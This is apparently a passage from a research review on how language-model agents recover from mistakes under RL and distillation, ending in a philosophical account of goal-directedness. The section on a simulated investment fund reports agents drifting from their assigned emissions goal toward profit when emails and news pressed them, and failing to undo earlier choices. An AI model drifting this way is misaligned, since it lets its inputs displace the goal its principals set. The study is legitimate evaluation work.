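A model reaches different states before and after RL, which would make the two versions' actions hard to compare. The researchers therefore took half their test states from each version's runs and sampled 16 actions from both versions in every state. They also built states that directly follow a mistake. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent farther from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the code so that it passed fewer tests. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

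| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the RL model's action was better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an inserted mistake where the RL model's action was better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Task success after an inserted mistake, without RL | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Task success after an inserted mistake, with RL | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The RL model's actions were usually better than the original model's after a mistake, but in ordinary states they were on average no better, and if anything slightly worse. This is stronger evidence of improved recovery than the success rates are, because an agent that had become generally better at the task should also have chosen better actions in ordinary states.

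The researchers introduced those mistakes themselves. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, they instead collected 191 partial runs in which either the original model or the RL model had made a faulty tool call. Given the same history, the RL model corrected the call with its next action in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

Recovery uses turns, so the benefit of RL depends on how many the agent has. The next table shows how RL changed the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate, in percentage points, at different shares of the full turn limit. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight runs succeeds. The prompt includes the number of turns remaining.

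| Task (full limit) | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | −1.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 | +10.8 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | −4.8 | +4.5 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| BFCL (24) | −0.5 | +2.0 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 0.0 | +3.4 | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The same trade-off is sharper in the larger model. On DeepCoder-MT, RL lowered its score from 42.8% to 31.5% with a quarter of the turns, but raised it from 56.8% to 66.5% with all ten.

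The reward helps explain this pattern, because it is the same whether the agent succeeds with its first submission or its ninth. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the quality of single actions fell by 0.097. An agent trained this way may be a poor choice for work such as bank transfers, where a mistake can be permanent. But RL doesn't have to cause this loss of quality. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, their agents scored an average of 7.5 points higher than ordinary RL agents when given a quarter of the turns, and about the same when given the full limit. Single actions in ordinary states improved too.

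RL also increased the number of tasks the agents could solve when given many attempts. The RL models stayed ahead of the original ones with up to 128 attempts, unlike in the earlier tests on single-turn reasoning. The original model gave the RL model's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but it gave the RL model's complete successful runs a much lower probability than the RL model did. This suggests that RL mainly made the agent more reliable at combining actions it could already take.

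The study compares each model only with itself before RL. A student that imitated the RL model's runs would also see that model's recoveries and might learn to recover just as well. The researchers also applied RL to DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student, and it helped when turns were plentiful, but they measured overall success, not recovery from a given mistake.

*ReflectPO* seems to contradict this, since its standard RL baseline made fewer errors but repaired about the same share of them. Before RL, its Qwen3-8B agent made at least one error in 84% of runs and later repaired 19% of its faulty steps, as judged by another language model. However, each model was measured on its own errors. If RL first eliminates the errors that are easiest to repair, the share repaired can stay level even though the agent has become better at repairing any given error. Zhu, Jin and colleagues avoid this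 problem by testing both versions on the same mistakes.

### Early mistakes that agents don't undo

He, Chang and colleagues studied mistakes from which agents seldom recover. They used the household tasks of ALFWorld, where a program with full access to the simulation can calculate L(s), the smallest number of actions needed to finish the task from any state s. A *pivotal mistake* is an action that increases L. If the action makes the task impossible, L becomes infinite.

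Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters each attempted 140 tasks, with a limit of 30 turns. Of the 262 failed runs, 155 (59%) contained a pivotal mistake. The first pivotal mistake came at a median of turn 8 to 12, depending on the model, and the models then spent an average of 18 to 21 more turns without recovering.

To test whether these runs could still have succeeded, the researchers replayed the 8-billion-parameter model's 72 failures of this kind with different interventions. The correct actions came from the program.

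| Intervention | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4–13% |
| Model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 7% | 2–12% |
| One correct action at a later turn (51 runs) | 17% | 8–28% |
| Correct action in place of the mistake | 59% | 48–70% |
| Mistake kept, correct actions at the next two turns | 58% | 48–69% |

Most of the mistakes were therefore repairable, and in more than half of the replays the model could finish by itself after two guided turns. Letting it choose again didn't help because it gave the wrong action a median probability of 99.9%. These errors were systematic, unlike the random slips in the two-state model, and resemble the error in the toy task where a cloned learner stays one move away from the good state.

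The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with on-policy distillation, using a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt as the teacher. The share of tasks that ended in failure fell from 79% to 56%, but the share that failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. Almost all the improvement came from a drop in the other failures, in which the agent ran out of turns without ever moving farther from completing the task.

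On-policy distillation made the original mistakes much less likely, with their median probability falling below 1 in 100,000. But the probability of the action recommended by the program stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn. This may slightly understate the improvement, since another action could sometimes have been equally good. Even so, the student failed again on about 70% of the 72 tasks.

### Why practice teaches little when a repair is rare

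A short formula explains how training can suppress a mistake without teaching the repair. After a mistake, let p(a) be the probability that the student takes action a, and let a* be the action that would repair the damage. Training gives each sampled action a weight w(a), which may come from a reward or from a teacher's scores. The network calculates p from a number for each action, called a logit. On average, the update to the logit of a* is

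$$g(a^*) = p(a^*)\,\big(w(a^*) - \mathbb{E}_p[w]\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the weight of the repair minus the average weight of the student's actions, and the factor in front is how often the student tries the repair. The formula comes from averaging the change in the logit of a* over the student's choices. Sampling a* changes that logit by w(a*)(1 − p(a*)), and sampling any other action b changes it by −w(b)p(a*).

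Suppose the repair has a weight of 1 and every other action has a weight of 0.

| Probability of the repair | Average update to its logit | Chance that eight tries include it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.8% |

A student that makes the repair once in a thousand tries gets an average update about 160 times smaller than one that makes it once in five. In on-policy distillation, the weight grows only logarithmically as the repair becomes rarer. This is too slow to offset the shrinking factor p(a*), so the update still approaches zero.

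When the teacher chooses the actions the student trains on, the size of the update depends mainly on how often the teacher makes the repair. PivotOPD, a method from He, Chang and colleagues, takes this approach. A teacher model reads each finished run, picks out turns where the student seems to have gone wrong, and names a better action for each one and for the next turn or two. A copy of the student receives the action as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. For the turns after a mistake, the student then trains on this text without seeing the hint. Like DAgger and some of the supervised repair datasets, the method provides advice in states that the student reached through its own mistakes. It also includes ordinary RL.

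The researchers tested recovery by replaying each of the 72 pivotal mistakes eight times with each version of the 8-billion-parameter model, which received no help after the mistake.

| Training | Recovery rate (task completed) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 20.3% |
| RL with advice at the mistake | 45.8% |
| RL with advice at the mistake and afterwards | 72.7% |

Advice for the turns after a mistake accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows. The researchers didn't test how well a model trained by RL alone recovers, so it's unclear how much of the 45.8% comes from advice. Better recovery may also add little to overall success. A 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded on 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks with both kinds of advice, and on 72.5% with only a stronger version of the advice at the mistake. The difference may be small because a student that avoids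 a mistake doesn't have to undo it. The researchers report a gain of 3.2 points on software problems, but they trained that agent without advice for the turns after a mistake.

The formula also helps explain why these results differ from those of Zhu, Jin and colleagues. Before RL, their models already succeeded after 39% of the inserted mistakes in FrozenLake and 23% in DeepCoder-MT, so RL had many recoveries to reinforce. After the pivotal mistakes in ALFWorld, the untrained model recovered only 8% of the time.

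### Recovery in ordinary runs

Larger agents repair many of their own mistakes without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of them (52%). Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired when the run showed that the agent had fixed the problem or worked around it, even if the agent never mentioned it.

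On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.9%. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. The models typically took about one step to notice an error, but the time from noticing to repairing it varied much more.

Repairing only some of the errors did not go with greater success. Among the 727 runs that contained errors, completion rates were as follows.

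| Errors repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

These figures don't measure how much a repair helps. Runs with fewer errors are more likely to end up in the first row because there is less to repair. An agent that repairs each error independently with 52% probability would repair everything in 52% of runs with one error but only 14% of runs with three. Easier tasks probably also lead to more repairs and more successes. The last row shows that some unrepaired errors are harmless.

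Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had repaired an error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what worked before. But an agent that repairs one type of error may already have been good at repairing that type, so the difference doesn't show that it learned anything during the run.

### When a tool fails

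Agents also have to recover from problems they didn't cause. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test this, with 830 questions that agents answer by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Each question has at least two separate solutions, and the benchmark can disable the first relevant function the agent tries. All the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse when this happened, even though no question required more than three reasoning steps.

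*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a later benchmark that distinguishes faults that produce an error message from silent ones, where the output looks valid but is wrong. For example, a shop's database might report a negative number of items in stock. Each kind of fault can be temporary or permanent. An agent recovers by retrying after a temporary fault, switching to another tool after a permanent one, or stopping if no alternative exists. The table shows average recovery rates for nine models whose prompts warned them that tools might fail.

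| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong output without a message | 28% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when every tool worked, and an average of 21.9% when one failed. With a prompt that warned of possible failures and explained how to respond, it completed 42.0% despite the faults. As with the word "Wait" after an arithmetic error, the model could often recover but didn't do so unprompted. However, the prompt also described recovery strategies, so it gave the model more help than "Wait" does.

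Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. This comparison is rough because the models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

### How long are the tasks that current agents complete?

Most of the training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't set a limit for the strongest agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks agents can complete, mainly using the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it indicates how difficult a task is, not how long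 the agent works.

In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It used longer tasks in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

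Success on long tasks could come from better recovery or from fewer mistakes. If a task takes 1,000 actions and no mistake can be repaired, an agent that succeeds half the time must make a mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,400 actions. An agent that can repair its mistakes could succeed as often while making many more of them. Because both agents could have the same time horizon, that measure doesn't distinguish between them. Giving both the same mistake, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues did with the agents they tested, would show which one recovers better.

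## What persistence and recovery show about goals

A high rate of recovery from mistakes can't by itself establish that a model is trying to achieve something, though recovery makes it look that way. Many things without goals also return to the same state after a push. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists and philosophers have tried to distinguish such things from those that have goals, mostly with examples from animals and simple machines.

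### A fixed end and varying means

James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo can keep changing his path to reach the same end, which the filings cannot do. James's criterion of mind was the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to reach them.

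James also described an experiment on a headless frog. When acid irritates its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot has been amputated, the frog often uses the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the frog's nervous system acts for a purpose, because they thought a simple mechanism wouldn't try a second movement when the first failed. James left open whether they were right. A second reflex, triggered by continued irritation, would produce the same movement. Similarly, an agent that switches tools after a failure may have learned only the rule "if this tool fails, call that one".

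Edward Tolman, who studied how rats learn mazes, added learning as a condition. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he credits the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry with the idea that behaviour is both persistent and docile. Persistent behaviour continues until it reaches some end, and docile behaviour, in the old sense of "teachable", changes with experience of what works. Tolman's example is a cat that the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut in a box. The cat kept trying to get out, and it learned how. A fly that keeps hitting a window pane is persistent but not docile. Tolman used "purpose" to describe behaviour and did not claim that it referred to a hidden inner event.

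Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, extended the idea to machines. They call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, meaning a definite relation in space or time between the object and another object or event. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the difference between the present state and the goal corrects the behaviour as it happens. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't because its movement has no final condition. A snake's strike is purposeful but too fast for feedback to correct it.

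Feedback is a hard condition for a reasoning trace to meet. The torpedo receives a signal from its target, but a student that has just written 340 + 68 = 398 receives no signal from the correct sum, 408, so it has to produce its own error signal by checking the addition. An agent often gets an error signal from its tools.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would cover people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces this aim to an earlier account by Gerd Sommerhoff, which also supplied one of Nagel's three conditions. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, states the three conditions as follows.

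- *Plasticity*: the system can reach the goal state by alternative paths or from different starting positions.
- *Persistence*: within limits, the system can adjust its behaviour to internal or external changes that threaten to keep it from the goal state.
- *Orthogonality*: the variables that govern the behaviour are independent, so that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any values of the others.

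Richard Braithwaite had already used the concept of plasticity in 1947. He treated it as a matter of degree, with a system being more plastic if it reaches its goal in a wider range of circumstances. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, still bases a definition of goal-directedness on his concept.

A standard example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. If the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, so the level returns to normal after drinking or sweating.

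But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom from any side, however often someone pushes it. Hull, in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), quotes a similar example from Albert Weiss. Nearly every raindrop reaches the ocean, by way of leaves, soil and streams, and we could call this its purpose, but we would mean only that it gets there. Orthogonality was supposed to exclude such cases, but Bedau finds a problem with each of the five readings he tries.

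| Extra condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | It admits a steel pendulum above a magnet |
| Those forces are also coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the water level |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, which match one to the other |
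| They are independent except for the balance that the system's own structure creates | It admits the marble, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |

Bedau blames the attempt to define goals without reference to value. A steady water level is good for the animal, while nothing benefits when the marble comes to rest. This diagnosis is hard to apply to a language model, because a correct answer is good for the user, but it isn't clear that anything is good for the model.

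James's card is a more practical way to separate these cases. If someone puts a barrier between the marble and the bottom of the bowl, the marble rests against it. A raindrop gets around stones, but it stays in a hollow even when a short climb would let it out. Neither can move away from where it is heading to get there, as James's frog does when it swims down to escape from under a jar.

The biologist Daniel McShea later looked for the source of persistence and plasticity outside the moving thing. A bacterium swimming towards food can recover from a knock because the chemical gradient that guides it extends to wherever it lands. Similarly, in Li and Goyal's distraction test, one small student recovered far more often when they preserved the opening paragraph of its trace, which shows that much of what kept it on course was text in its context.

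The marble is a problem for McShea's account too, because the bowl surrounds it and redirects it from every point. We could accept this and call the marble very slightly goal-directed. Nagel rejected a similar move, arguing that a term that fits nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything. But a measure of degree can still be useful if it ranks the marble far below the mammal.

### Missing objects and rival goals

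Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal by a relation to another object, but the object may be missing. A cat may wait at a mouse hole with no mouse behind it, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised as the problem of the missing goal-object. An agent can likewise search sensibly for a deleted file, although no signal from the file can guide it.

One reply places the goal in the searcher's mind. Okasha attributes a view of this kind to Andrew Woodfield, who held that core cases of goal-directedness involve wanting something, and that other cases count if they involve an inner state suitably similar to a want. Nagel objected that a tadpole develops into a frog without anything much like a desire. Another reply is that we can define the goal by what the system would do. The cat would pounce if a mouse appeared, and the agent would open the file and stop searching if it found the file.

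Scheffler also raised the problem that one piece of behaviour fits many goals. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day. This keeps the light around them fairly constant, and Wright thought it kept their oxygen supply constant too. Adding artificial light separates the two, so an experimenter can tell which one the movement tracks. Wright's biology was not quite right, but the same method can be used in other cases.

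A student model's goal might be to reach the right answer, or it might be to write text that resembles a good solution. Both goals lead to the same behavior on ordinary problems, but they lead to different behavior when a problem has no solution or when the usual wording of a correction would follow a calculation that was already right.

### A test in five parts

These conditions and objections lead to five measurements, which apply only to a goal that the tester has specified in advance.

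1. Return after disturbance: introduce a mistake or an obstacle, and compare the success rate with that of undisturbed runs.
2. Use of a new route: block the usual means and count how often the system reaches the end by another.
3. Effort in proportion to the obstacle: make the obstacle larger or smaller and measure how the amount of extra work changes, including when there is no obstacle at all.
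4. Stopping: measure whether the system stops when it reaches the end, and whether it gives up or reports failure when the end is impossible.
5. Success under unfamiliar disturbances: use kinds of disturbance that were absent from training.

The marble passes the first part and fails the second. The third part guards against overcorrection, which Rosenblueth and colleagues illustrate with a machine that swings further past its target each time and finally misses it. Under the fourth, an agent gets no credit for repeating a hopeless action. The fifth covers the possibility that the frog has a second reflex, since a stock of learned responses should fail when the disturbance is new.

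A system can fail any part of these tests because it lacks the ability, so the tests should use tasks that it can do when nobody interferes. The next table applies the tests to three cases: a model that writes "wait" and repeats its answer, a model that corrects 340 + 68 = 398 to 408, and an agent that finishes its task with a second tool after the first one fails.

| Part | "Wait", same answer | Corrected sum | Second tool |
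|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Fails if the answer was wrong; no test if it was right | Passes | Passes |
| New route | Fails | Passes only if it checks the sum in another way | Passes |
| Proportionate effort | Fails if "wait" is as common after right answers | One repair is too little evidence | Passes if it retries after brief faults and switches after lasting ones |
| Stopping | Fails if it keeps rechecking | Passes if it moves on to 500 − 408 | Needs a case where no tool works |
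| Unfamiliar disturbance | Not tested | Depends on the training data | Weak evidence if the prompt named the second tool |

A model that writes "wait" and then keeps its answer has not necessarily failed, since a person who checks a correct sum also ends up with the same answer. To tell whether it failed, we need to compare what the model does after right answers with what it does after wrong ones.

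In the second case, adding 340 and 68 again only repeats the same method. A student that instead computed 17 × 25 − 17 = 408 would have reached the same number by a different method. Even that would be compatible with both rival goals, because a solution that includes a correction also resembles many good solutions in the training data.

The case for goals is strongest for the agent, but it needs the right controls. In ToolMaze, a benchmark of faulty tools, an agent can recover from a temporary fault by retrying. The recovery rate after permanent faults, which is much lower, is therefore better evidence about whether agents use new routes. The benchmark also covers half of the fourth part by giving credit for stopping when no alternative exists.

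### Navigation in changed grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with measurements of a model's activations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, received a complete grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like. Each run was limited to one and a half times the number of moves in the shortest path.

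The agent chose optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the agent was not relying on one familiar layout. In Nagel's terms, this is evidence of plasticity but not of persistence, because the researchers changed the grids before each run and never moved the agent or the goal during one.

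Another experiment set up a rival goal. Some grids contained a key, which was necessary in one version and useless in the others.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key, but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two shortest paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, without a key | 75.5% | – |

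In the version with a key and no door, 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The model pursued the goal perfectly in the grids with a locked door, so those grids alone would not have shown that keys attract it even when they have no use.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The better kind identified about 70% of the squares and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. When the goal-object is missing, an agent that misreads the map may therefore be heading for the place where it represents the goal.

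That figure may partly reflect chance, because with only four possible moves, an inaccurate reconstruction will sometimes match a wrong move. The researchers could change the agent's choices by altering its activations directly, but only when they altered all layers at once. The probes therefore show that the activations contain information about the goal, but not that the agent uses it in the form the probes read.

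### Prediction from a goal

A measure from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, starts from prediction. As Arghal and colleagues explain, it builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work and scores a system by how well a proposed utility function predicts its behaviour. In a simple form, with $|A|$ possible actions at each step, the score is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{1/|A|}\right]$$

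Here $p_\beta$ predicts the actions of an agent that pursues the utility with precision β and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. If β is 0, $p_\beta$ gives every action the same probability and the score is 0.

Suppose an agent in a grid makes the one useful move 90% of the time and splits the other 10% equally among the remaining three moves. If the proposed goal predicts exactly these probabilities, the score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.033/0.25), or about 0.95 per step. A perfectly predictable agent would score ln 4, about 1.39, and one that moves at random would score 0.

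The score is an average over the states that the agent reaches. If the agent almost never makes a mistake, its behavior after a mistake hardly affects the score, even if that behavior is random. Scoring the states that follow an inserted mistake separately would avoid this. The goal must also be fixed beforehand, because the utility function "write 102" perfectly predicts a student that always writes 102.

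### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep an assigned goal when they are encouraged to pursue another. The agents managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. In one setting, emails and news articles encouraged them to pursue profit instead, but didn't order them to. In another, the researchers instructed them to pursue profit for a while as a means to the original goal and then switch back.

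The researchers divided the shares into those that fitted the assigned goal and those that fitted its rival. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal. The drift score compares a test run with a baseline run that had no pressure or switching:

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invested 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2. A second score measures how many unsuitable shares the agent failed to sell after it should have switched back. Each setting used 20 random seeds.

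The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, pressure produced drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Telling the agent to ignore everything except the goal greatly reduced drift for both goals.

Switching back to the original goal was harder, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resumed correct buying in all 240 runs, some after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. The other agents also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares. Some agents thus followed the original goal in new decisions without undoing their earlier ones.

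An agent that is only under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did before, but after a switch, repetition leads it away from the goal. The switch setting therefore comes much closer to James's idea of a fixed end pursued by varying means. The difference between the two results suggests that some apparent persistence was only habit.

Arike and colleagues tested this explanation. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the instructions can't be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies, which resembles self-conditioning. However, most correlations between drift in this version and drift in the original were not statistically significant. They also consider the simulation too easy for comparing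 newer models.

### Does copied recovery count?

Suppose a student learned all its repairs by imitating a teacher and passes all five parts of the test. Whether it is goal-directed depends on whether the criterion includes how the student learned the behaviour.

Nagel wanted a purely behavioural definition of goal-directedness, so for him it doesn't matter whether a model's recovery was copied. Rosenblueth and colleagues likewise set aside the internal structure of the object they study. Arike and colleagues follow Dennett in treating a system as a rational agent when this gives useful predictions, and make no claim about its inner states. On these views, corrections by the student that Tsui fine-tuned on other models' traces would count as fully as those of a model that had learned to make them by RL.

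According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process must have an endpoint at which it stops and an evolved program that guides it there. Nagel replied that nobody observes the program when judging that an animal has a goal. Okasha rejects this argument because how we recognise something can differ from what makes it what it is. On Wright's account of goals, which also refers to causes, a system does B for the sake of G only if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency.

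Mayr's examples suggest that a model need not be trained on its own results to have goals. A salmon returning to its native stream may be making the journey for the first time, but it follows an inherited program shaped by selection on its ancestors' results. If training can play the part of evolution, a distilled student is in a similar position. Outcome-based RL reinforced the teacher's successful repairs, so the student's repairs exist partly because repairs of that kind worked.

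However, SFT copies indiscriminately, including every "wait" that checked nothing, so the student may have a given habit only because it appeared alongside something useful. Outcome-based RL has the same problem, since it gives every token in an attempt the same score. On Wright's account, then, knowing the training method isn't enough to settle the matter for either model, because we would need to know whether a particular habit spread because it helped.

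Results can also guide behaviour during a single attempt, which is the kind of guidance Rosenblueth and colleagues had in mind. Whether a model is guided this way doesn't depend on how it was trained. A student that only copied traces may react to each failed test, while a model trained by RL may carry out a fixed routine that happened to earn rewards. Tolman's complaint about Thorndike's theory of learning, which Ritchie reprints, concerns this difference between being trained by rewards and being guided by results. In Thorndike's theory, an animal learns because pleasantness is "shot at it, as from a squirt gun" after it has acted, whether or not it achieved something it wanted. A reward at the end of a trace works in much the same way, so on Tolman's view the reward alone would not make the behaviour purposive.

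A third position, which Okasha discusses for biology, is that people may project goals onto organisms, either as a bias or as a useful way to think about them. Under the useful version, what matters for a language model is only whether talk of a goal improves predictions. Neither this version nor Nagel's view would distinguish between two models that behaved identically in every possible state, but Mayr and Wright could still tell them apart by their histories.

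Even if we judge goals only by behaviour, a model's training history matters in practice because nobody can test every state. A tester who tried Kumar and colleagues' SFT and RL models only on another model's faulty programs would have rated the two about equal, although only the RL model could improve its own programs. Knowing the training method helps a tester identify which disturbances are unfamiliar to a model, and for a student that has only copied a teacher, these include its own mistakes.
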